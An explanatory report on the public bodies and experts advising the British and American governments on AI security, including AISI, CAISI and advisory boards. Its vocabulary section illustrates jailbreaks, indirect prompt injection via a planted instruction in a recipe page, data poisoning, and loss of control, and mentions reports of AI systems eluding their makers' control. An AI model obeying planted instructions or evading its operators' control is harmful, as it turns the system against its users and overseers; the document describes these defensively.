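# How security experts advise the United States and British governments on AI safety

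## Which public bodies advise on AI safety, and what does advising mean?

The British and American governments each run a small public body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and tells ministers and officials about its risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has more than 100 technical staff and describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of those risks. The United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and standards.

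Both bodies spend much of their time on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In December 2026 these include the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but not a phone's autocorrect. Machine-learning researchers do part of the work. Security specialists also matter because many of the questions come from their field, such as who might attack a system, how, and what would break first.

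### Advice and regulation

AISI and CAISI are advisers. They test products, report the results and draft guidance, and someone else decides what to do. Unlike a regulator, they cannot order a company to change a product, refuse it a licence or fine it.

The journalist Garance Burke compared AI testing with car testing in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, an American regulator, crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. AI testing began voluntarily, when the leading companies agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with the Commerce Department's new institute.

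According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre helps industry develop voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, described this voluntary approach more bluntly in May 2025, as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*: "we're not going to regulate it."

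British ministers reached a similar position in a different way. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair, Ian Hogarth, described the institute's "core work" as building the capacity to assess risks so that policymakers know about them. He also noted that Britain had passed no new AI legislation, explaining that premature or overly broad rules can damage innovation in a fast-moving field.

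In practice, advice takes the form of documents and test results. In early December 2026, NIST was inviting comments by 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI model's help. An earlier draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, offered methods for "voluntary adoption" by anyone who scores language models on standard tests. Neither draft is legally binding. CAISSI also publishes assessments of particular models, including several from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

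Advice can still have consequences when somebody with power acts on it. The American centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to help evaluate AI when the government buys it. A developer could lose a customer because of a poor result, though the centre itself has not punished anyone.

### From taskforce to AI Security Institute

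The British body began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. When Hogarth took charge in June, DSIT employed one researcher in frontier AI. Within three months the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth explained in its *First progress report* (2023) that the name changed because more capable systems might add significantly to existing dangers. A model that writes software well could make cyberattacks easier, and one that understands biology could make biological threats worse. Hogarth also made what is still the basic case for a public testing body, that a neutral third party should develop the tests for such abilities because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

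In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first publicly backed institute of its kind in the world, according to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Meyer (2025) recalled in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute's original targets included the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons and the possibility that humanity could lose control of a superintelligent system.

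The UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which it would run jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The government also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) repeated the reasoning ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee.

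Critics took the new name as a sign of a narrower focus. "Safety" had also covered misinformation from chatbots and the wider effects of AI on society, according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. Thian described a move away from reliable and ethical AI. AI Now, a research institute critical of the large technology companies, objected instead to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw the government moving towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that these models have security weaknesses that could endanger the country.

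Kyle answered that the work "won't change", and Hogarth maintained that the focus had been on security from the start. The institute's first published tests, from April 2024, covered hacking, chemistry and biology, the strength of models' protections, and autonomous behaviour, which fits Hogarth's account. But the 2023 taskforce had brought in two specialists from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to design "social evaluations", and by 2025 the government was ruling out bias as a focus. Some of the social research remained, and in October 2026 AISI's home page still prominently featured its experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, which the journal *Science* had published.

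### Three American names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. In April 2024 the US and British governments signed a memorandum agreeing that their institutes would work together on tests, standards and research. The institutes later carried out a joint pre-deployment test, meaning a test by outsiders before a model's public release. American papers from this period often shorten the US institute's name to "US AISI", which is easy to confuse with the British institute's abbreviation.

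After President Trump took office, the institute waited for changes. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan that would have kept the word "safety" in the name, and an early draft of the press release left the institute with largely the same responsibilities. Days later, in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He explained in his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer face such limits.

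In *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*, Robertson of the technology site The Verge described the change as a shift away from overall safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, was less concerned. Its response, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

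The Commerce Department's list of duties supports a reading between the two. Testing and voluntary agreements remained, but the department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which leaves less room for diffuse or still speculative harms. It also told the centre to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a diplomatic task with little connection to safety.

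The third name, CAISSI, followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". He had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). Reuters was using the new name by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

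The word "safety" had already gone, so critics of this change complained about accuracy. Researchers and AI companies generally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order applies the term to everything that American law already defines as AI, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Some experts called the label more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would not adopt the label.

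The change had little effect on the centre's formal duties. Officials replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout the 2025 list of duties and removed the references to one NIST laboratory, but left the rest almost word for word the same. A CAISSI document about "SI systems" concerns the same technology as a CAISI document about AI systems.

### The security agencies around them

Neither body runs spies or defends networks. For knowledge of real attackers they depend on older and larger agencies.

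In Britain the main partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, including that of AI. It has experience of how intruders get into systems and how organisations can keep them out. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which intercepts communications and so can learn what hostile states and criminals are attempting. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, was already on the taskforce's advisory board by September 2023.

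The United States divides this work between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA collects signals intelligence and protects the networks that carry military and classified information. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so the NSA can contribute secret knowledge that CAISI's published work has to leave out. Such knowledge now affects policy because Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses a classified threshold of hacking ability to single out certain models.

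The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. It contributes working contact with the organisations that an attack would hit. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour exercise in 2024 in which CISA and private companies rehearsed the response to a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system. In August 2026 CISA and the Treasury launched Gold Eagle, a tool for handling reports of software flaws that AI has found. It picks out duplicates and helps staff confirm which flaws are real, according to Jamison (2026) in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. CISA has had to do this work while rebuilding after staff cuts, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure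 threats*.

### The testers' vocabulary

Most of the terms in the advisers' reports come from computer security, and a single example, a school with a homework chatbot, can illustrate nearly all of them.

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they would target. The school's threat model might describe a pupil who wants a finished essay, can type anything into the chatbot but cannot alter its software, and would try to write prompts that get it to break its rules.

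Red teaming means authorised attempts to make a system fail, so that its owners can fix the faults. For example, two teachers might spend an afternoon trying to trick the chatbot into writing the essay before any pupil does. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for the American intelligence agencies, defines AI red teaming as a "time-bound evaluation". The time limit matters when reading results, because a team that finds no faults may simply have run out of time.

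A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as filtering its answers or training it to refuse. For example, the school's chatbot might decline to write essays and offer hints instead. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The pupil might ask the chatbot to play a novelist whose hero reads a complete essay aloud. In its April 2024 tests, AISI found that even basic jailbreaks could bypass the safeguards on publicly available models.

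Agent hijacking is an attack on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. The attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, so that the agent serves the attacker. Specialists also call this indirect prompt injection. For example, a prankster might hide the words "order forty lemons" in a recipe page, and an agent doing someone's weekly shop would then order them. Unlike a jailbreak, which is carried out by the model's own user, agent hijacking makes the user the victim, and that user may have done nothing wrong.

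### Three kinds of adversarial risk

"Adversarial risk" usually means the risk that someone attacks an AI system or uses one to attack others. These two dangers call for different defences. The advisers must also address a third, which can arise without a human attacker.

Attacks on AI systems target the model or the software around it. They include agent hijacking and several techniques on In-Q-Tel's list of intentional failures, such as data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, and model extraction, where an attacker copies a model by studying its answers. Defending against these attacks falls mostly to developers and the organisations that deploy AI.

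In attacks carried out with AI, the model is the attacker's tool and may be working exactly as its makers intended. In the slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, NIST computer scientist Nelson (2026) distinguished AI as the "victim or target" of an incident from AI used to deceive, for example by helping an attacker write more convincing fraudulent messages. Nelson noted that defenders can use deception too, such as a decoy system that lures intruders. The Japan AI Safety Institute made a similar distinction between protecting AI systems from cyberattacks and the abuse of AI to strengthen such attacks. Safeguards on the model offer only limited protection against this abuse, because an attacker can switch to another model. The likely victims therefore also need better defences, which the NCSC and CISA help with.

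The remaining possibility is that an AI system itself acts against its operators. This is usually called loss of control when the operators cannot reliably stop or correct the system. A 2021 In-Q-Tel scheme for sorting incidents handles this badly, because it put "unauthorized decisions" among unintentional failures, next to user error, and reserved the intentional category for human attackers. A threat model for loss of control has to treat the system as a possible adversary with its own abilities and access to the operators' computers. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing".

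A real case can fit more than one of these categories. If an attacker hijacks an agent and makes it delete its owner's files, the agent has been attacked and also used to attack its owner. Until investigators find the planted instruction, the agent may appear to have misbehaved unprompted.

The two advisory bodies also differ in how openly they say they work on the third danger, loss of control. AISI's main activities include research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and on control (keeping them in check if they do not). Loss of control does not appear in CAISI's list of duties, although the phrase "demonstrable risks, such as" allows for risks that are not listed. The centre has since issued key practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of models, when a system may have no users outside the company building it.

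## How do experts reach the British government?

In mid-2023 the British government employed almost nobody with experience of frontier AI. To gain that expertise, it set up an advisory board, hired researchers as civil servants, enlisted outside laboratories and security firms, funded research through grants and took on an international scientific review. Direct hiring has been the most important of these channels. There is little public record of the board's work, while AISI's staff test the models, brief the security agencies and, in one case, have advised the Prime Minister in person.

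### The advisory board of September 2023

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, announced the board in his first report as chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce and named seven initial members. Two were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for pioneering deep learning. Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit.

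Three more held senior security posts: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, who had earlier founded and invested in technology companies. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, represented people who would use AI in front-line work. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was helping to organise the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November.

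Combining machine-learning researchers with security officials made sense for adversarial risk. The researchers can judge what the next model might be able to do, but ordinarily see no intelligence about who would misuse it. Security officials tend to have that intelligence but lack the expertise to judge the models. The board offered Collins, Keast-Butler and van Someren, who could already get a minister's attention, contact with people who understood the models. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the board's advice could reach them directly through him.

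It is hard to establish whether much advice reached the government this way. Hogarth thanked the members in May 2024 for their support over the previous year. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's website still mentioned an advisory board of "national security and machine learning leaders", naming only Bengio as an example. The government does not appear to have published any minutes. In October 2023 a member of Parliament asked for the taskforce's terms of reference. The minister's reply, Scully's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), described the fixed terms of the AI Council, an older advisory body, but gave no terms of reference for the taskforce.

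Other advisory groups have been more open. Officials published minutes of the AI Council's meetings, including its last in June 2023, when the Secretary of State thanked members for helping to develop Britain's early AI strategy (AI Council, 2023). The government's digital service announces meetings of its Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which has an independent chair and 14 outside members. The panel first met in March 2026, with a minister present. It deals with the government's own AI products, a less sensitive subject than biological weapons. Secrecy may well be justified for some of what the 2023 board discussed, but that hardly explains the lack of a current membership list.

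The choice of members also shaped what counted as a danger. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, spoke to former members of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government body. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had been its interim chair, called Hogarth's concern with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) "a misleading framing" and asked what regulators should do in practice now. Another former member, who spoke anonymously, thought the taskforce used the word "safety" differently from others in the field.

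### Hiring researchers as civil servants

In June 2023, Hogarth found only one frontier AI researcher in DSIT, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join that April. Hogarth measured the team's growth by its combined experience, which was more than 50 years by September and, according to Hogarth (2023), 150 years by the end of October. A few veterans can raise that total a lot, so headcount is a better guide. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by July 2026, when DSIT (2026) published its annual report.

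Early recruits had worked at large companies such as Microsoft and DeepMind, or at smaller AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research. Some kept academic posts, including Yarin Gal, who became the taskforce's research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. The institute's *Third progress report*, from early 2024, reported 23 new researchers since October, along with leaders from DeepMind and Oxford.

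Pay was the main obstacle to recruiting experts. In his second progress report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, Hogarth wrote that persuading leading researchers to join was the hardest part of building the team, because pay in machine learning had "ballooned" and the big AI companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. The government has not closed the pay gap. A 2026 advertisement, Jobsgopublic's *Director AISI*, offered the institute's next director between £100,000 and £162,500. Instead of high pay, the government could offer early access to unreleased models, a large supply of computing power and a part in public decisions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judged that the institute had attracted top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector.

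Slow hiring was another obstacle, and the rules on it changed. The law normally requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of these appointments, allow exceptions. The Civil Service Commission (2024) reminded departments in a letter that they can approve exceptions themselves, for up to two years, for posts below the second pay band of the senior civil service. For posts at or above that band, they need the Commission's approval.

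The institute approached the regulator in 2024 because AI specialists were used to starting work about a week after applying. They settled on what the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) calls "Class Approvals". The regulator approves a type of appointment, with conditions, before anyone knows who will fill it. The institute could use the approval only for certain roles, and had to give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and report whom it hired. The regulator began with a small number, monitored the results, and then raised DSIT's allowance. It has since extended the arrangement to other organisations.

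One condition is that the regulator publishes the more senior appointments. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments dated between April and October 2025, all for 24 months. They include the heads of testing and alignment, a chief information security officer, and several software and research engineers. Pay Band 2 is normally the level of a director, who runs a large part of a department. The regulator notes that the band can refer to a person's salary as well as to the grade of the role, so the institute seems to have used it to pay engineers like senior managers. There may be more of these appointments, since the regulator leaves out people whose names it withholds for confidentiality.

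These appointments have drawbacks. Those that began in spring 2025 end in spring 2027, and the institute will have to find a way to keep those people or replace them, when hiring has not become any cheaper. Hiring without open competition also favours candidates whom the existing staff already know, in a field where a handful of laboratories and non-profits trained most of the specialists. Interviewers can judge whether a candidate is good enough, but they cannot tell who would have applied if the job had been advertised.

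Such appointments were already sensitive. In its August 2024 letter, the regulator cited interest in several recent exceptions across government and the importance of public trust in them. DSIT defended its record in *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024*, explaining that many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff at the institute, who had skills the Civil Service then lacked.

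### From the institute to Downing Street

Some of the people who came in this way now advise the most senior members of the government. Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, joined in October 2023 and was the institute's chief technology officer by May 2024. In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She divided her time between Number 10 and the institute and reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). For about a year, the head of the government's technical testing programme could therefore tell the Prime Minister about a result directly.

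Experts have also moved in the other direction. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director from 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer and had experience of crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents, according to his official biography (UK government, *Adam Beaumont*). He returned to GCHQ in August 2026 (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). His successor, Henry de Zoete, had advised the Prime Minister on AI until July 2024 and led the work on the Bletchley summit and the creation of the institute (Oxford Martin School, *Henry de Zoete*). Nate Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer at the same time, had been head of safety at the original taskforce and later led the institute's research and evaluation teams (UK government, *Nate Burnikell*).

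De Zoete and Burnikell took over during a reorganisation. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, although the institute's website still listed it under DSIT in November. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also announced a new AI Taskforce to direct the government's overall AI strategy, supported by a prime ministerial adviser. This taskforce is separate from Hogarth's 2023 taskforce, and its stated purpose is to unlock AI's opportunities for growth and public services.

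At the end of September 2026, Leung gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and the AI Taskforce's security adviser, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says a new prime ministerial adviser will be appointed "in due course". The institute is now formally closer to the Prime Minister than it was under DSIT. Whether it has better access probably depends on who the new adviser is and whether that person also knows the institute's work from the inside.

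### Contracts, partnerships and secondments

Eight weeks before the Bletchley summit, Hogarth announced partnerships with organisations that already had the skills the 2023 taskforce needed, because the taskforce could not wait until it had hired enough people.

The taskforce's main partner on cyber risk was Trail of Bits, an American firm that secures heavily targeted organisations. The firm was to examine where cybersecurity and frontier AI overlap, in work led by Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in checking software for systems whose failure could kill people. Khlaaf had also led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model, Codex, while working there. She had therefore worked in both software auditing and AI evaluation, two professions that had little contact at the time. A traditional software auditor checks whether a program meets its specification, but nobody can write a complete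 specification for a general-purpose language model, so its auditors must also decide what to check.

Before OpenAI and Anthropic released certain models, ARC Evals, now called METR, had tested them for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly whether a model could copy itself, obtain resources and adjust to obstacles without human help. The taskforce asked ARC Evals to assess risks "just beyond the frontier", meaning those the next generation of models might bring. Hogarth also planned to engage Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, and a team under Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton at RAND, the American policy research organisation, to work on the same agenda. The Center for AI Safety, under Dan Hendrycks, was to help the taskforce reach the wider scientific community before the summit.

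The taskforce drew on a small circle of experts. Christiano, who sat on its advisory board, had co-founded the centre that ARC Evals grew out of. Redwood Research, one of the taskforce's partners, had previously employed some of its staff. By the end of October 2023 Hogarth counted 11 partner organisations, working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

Hogarth described most of this work in the future tense and gave no contract values. His September report is good evidence of whom the government turned to, but not of what they told it. Secondments, in which an employer lends an employee for a fixed period, are easier to follow because the employee works inside the government. The two specialists from the Collective Intelligence Project, both co-founders, joined the taskforce on secondment.

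As the institute built up its own team, its most prominent partnerships shifted towards AI developers. *Our 2025 year in review*, by its then director, Beaumont, describes joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic to find weaknesses in their safeguards against biological misuse, and a research agreement with Google DeepMind to share data and publish jointly. These partnerships give government researchers knowledge that no outside consultant could supply, but they also make the companies the government examines one of its main sources of expertise.

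### Grants and open calls

Researchers can also do work for the government without joining it. The institute has put more than £15 million into grants, and Beaumont reported that the programmes it launched or expanded in 2025 drew thousands of proposals. One of these was the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025. According to the trade association techUK (2025), it supports research on subjects including how to test how well AI systems resist misuse.

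Grants reach people whom recruitment would miss, such as a professor with a laboratory to run or a specialist who lives abroad. But the results arrive slowly, usually as research papers that someone at the institute must read and explain to officials. Cavanaugh and Camilleri doubt that this is the best use of scarce staff. They want the institute to concentrate on what only it can do, and they name "becoming a research funder" as an example of what to avoid. Beaumont answered, in effect, that no single organisation can solve AI security.

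The institute has also asked for help without offering money. Hogarth's first report ended its list of partners with an appeal for other organisations to come forward. In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, its software for testing models, as open-source code and asked for feedback. Outside experts can therefore find faults in the government's testing methods without a contract or a security clearance. Evaluators elsewhere, including some in the United States, have since adopted the software.

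### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety and agreed to an international review of the science. According to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, he became the review's chair and Britain, as host, agreed to provide the staff to organise the work. AISI took on that job. An interim version of the review appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in early 2025.

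The latest edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India later that month. It runs to 220 pages with 1,451 references, as the think tank BISI noted in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed. They gathered existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well the available protections work, and said where scientists disagree. They did not run new experiments for the report.

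Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the United Nations, the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and 29 nations each nominated a member. The members listed in the UK government's 2025 *International AI Safety Report* included Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science adviser. Panel members advise Bengio on the content and promote the findings at home, but the independent experts have full discretion over the text.

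The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which inspired the International AI Safety Report, works differently. Governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to disown the result. Bengio's writers can work faster and need not soften a finding to satisfy a delegation. They have also published updates between editions. The *Second Key Update* (2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management, and stated that panel members had given only technical feedback.

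The same update said it did not support "any particular policy or regulatory approach". This neutrality probably helps countries with very different views on regulation to take part. It also means that a British minister can learn from the report that a danger is credible and how strong the evidence is, but has to ask someone else, often AISI or the National Cyber Security Centre, what to do about it.

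### Following a finding to a minister

Public documents rarely show a piece of expert advice at every stage, but they nearly do for one study of AI agents. In 2025 AISI and Grey Swan, an AI security company, ran a large red-teaming exercise on agents and identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. That December Beaumont included the figure in a list of the institute's ten main achievements of the year.

Six months later the study reached Parliament. A member had asked whether DSIT had assessed the risks to British-developed AI systems from poisoned data, manipulated models and compromised software suppliers, and whether it would publish guidance. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan called the exercise the largest of its kind to date and said it had found "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities".

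The number passed from the testers to their director and then to a minister, and was rounded along the way. The minister cited it as a sign of the institute's expertise. The documents do not show whether it changed any decision in government, because the briefings that officials wrote in between are not public.

A case from April 2026 moved faster and led to action. AISI analysed Mythos, a new model from Anthropic, and found a substantial increase in capability. On 15 April, two ministers warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that new models were becoming able to do work that had "previously required rare expertise", such as finding weaknesses in software. The government's announcement, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), cited AISI's analysis. Richard Horne, chief executive of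 the National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar appeal in the *Financial Times* at about the same time.

The link between a test and a ministerial act is much firmer here, because the government itself presented the two together. But nobody has published what Beaumont told the ministers, or whether the news went through him at all. Leung, who then worked for both the institute and the Prime Minister, could have told Downing Street herself. The institute's leaders have since written to the Prime Minister publicly. The institute posted de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on its website on 30 November 2026.

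## How do experts reach the American government?

Outside experts advise the American government through committees, research agreements and public consultations. Since October 2026, some of their advice has also gone to a task force that answers to the President. A 1972 law requires advisory committees to work largely in public, but much of the advice on AI security doesn't go through these committees. Several advisory bodies have been short-lived. The Department of Homeland Security's AI board lasted about nine months, and the President's task force began with a term of 120 days.

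### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, when agencies had accumulated many committees and some let an industry advise in private on matters that affected its profits. The Act applies when the President or an agency, seeking collective advice, sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders. The agency must file a charter stating the group's purpose, and the members must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. The agency must also announce meetings in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), normally hold them in public, and let anyone read the minutes and working papers. Most charters lapse after two years unless renewed.

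Officials can close a meeting that would reveal classified information or trade secrets, both of which are common in AI security. The Act also leaves out many ordinary ways of asking for advice. Suppose a department wants to know whether a new model could help someone shut down a power station. The Act applies if the department convenes twelve professors and asks them to agree on a recommendation, but not if it telephones each of them for a personal opinion, hires them, pays a laboratory to study the question, or asks a group made up entirely of federal employees. Congress also exempted the Central Intelligence Agency's committees and allowed the Secretary of Homeland Security to exempt that department's.

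Officials can have good reasons to use these other routes. Chartering a committee can take months, and the model in question may be on sale by then. Some subjects, such as how to break into a power station, should not be discussed in public. But when officials use these routes, outsiders cannot check who gave the advice or whether anyone in the room disagreed.

The Act does have some force when someone sues to enforce it. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission did much of its work in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued. In June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Act covered the commission, which then had to open its meetings and publish its records.

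### The national committee and the Homeland Security board

The National AI Advisory Committee comes closest to what Congress had in mind when it passed the 1972 Act. Congress provided for the committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and in April 2022 the Commerce Department appointed the first 27 members from companies, universities and non-profits. The committee advises the President and the White House office that coordinates AI policy, meets in public and publishes its recommendations. NIST provides the staff.

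Its members have had to consider jobs, education, civil rights, economic competition and police use of AI, which leaves limited time for adversarial risk. Some of their work did bear on that risk, including a November 2023 recommendation for a system for reporting harmful incidents involving AI, similar to the "adverse event" reports that doctors file about medicines. The committee could not set up such a system itself, and three years later the White House was still working out how AI companies should report incidents.

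President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a more specialised group, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, to advise the Secretary of Homeland Security and the operators of critical infrastructure on using AI safely. The order placed the board under the section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the Secretary exempt a committee from the 1972 rules.

Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, announced 22 members of the department's AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. Thirteen ran companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the heads of Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. Five came from civil rights groups, think tanks and other non-profits. The others were the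 Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and the White House science adviser.

Critics objected that the companies selling AI would be advising on how cautiously the country should use it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru was among those who likened the arrangement to foxes guarding a hen house. Mayorkas wanted advice from people who build and use the technology, and he had deliberately left out social media companies. His reasoning has some merit, because a pipeline operator knows what would happen if its control software failed and a professor may not. But that is a reason to send the engineer who runs the control room rather than the chief executive, who is better placed to commit the company to a policy than to find a fault in a threat model.

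The board's main product was a framework of roles and responsibilities that the department published in November 2024 after consulting the members. It sorted the dangers into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design or implementation. It then recommended voluntary measures for each kind of organization. For example, cloud providers should watch for suspicious activity, developers should test their models for dangerous abilities, and infrastructure operators should keep monitoring AI after they install it.

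On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the department dismissed every member of its advisory committees, including this board, and Trump revoked Biden's order. The framework was then two months old, and the board had no members left to press companies to follow it.

### The consortium and the testing agencies

NIST has involved far more organisations than either committee by treating them as research partners. In February 2024 it launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 members, including AI developers, universities, banks, civil society groups and state governments. Each signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract that lets a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, data and equipment, although the laboratory does not pay the partner.

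The members divided into working groups on red teaming, testing for dangerous abilities, model safety and security, labelling AI-generated content, and managing the risks of generative AI. This suits technical work because an engineer can help build a test without waiting for 200 organisations to agree on a recommendation. It also makes influence hard to trace, since a reader of a NIST document usually cannot tell which member suggested a passage or which suggestions NIST rejected.

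The consortium continued after the change of administration, but NIST changed its terms. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a revised agreement, dropping "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it sought and instead asking members to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". Members could still contribute what they knew about attacks on models.

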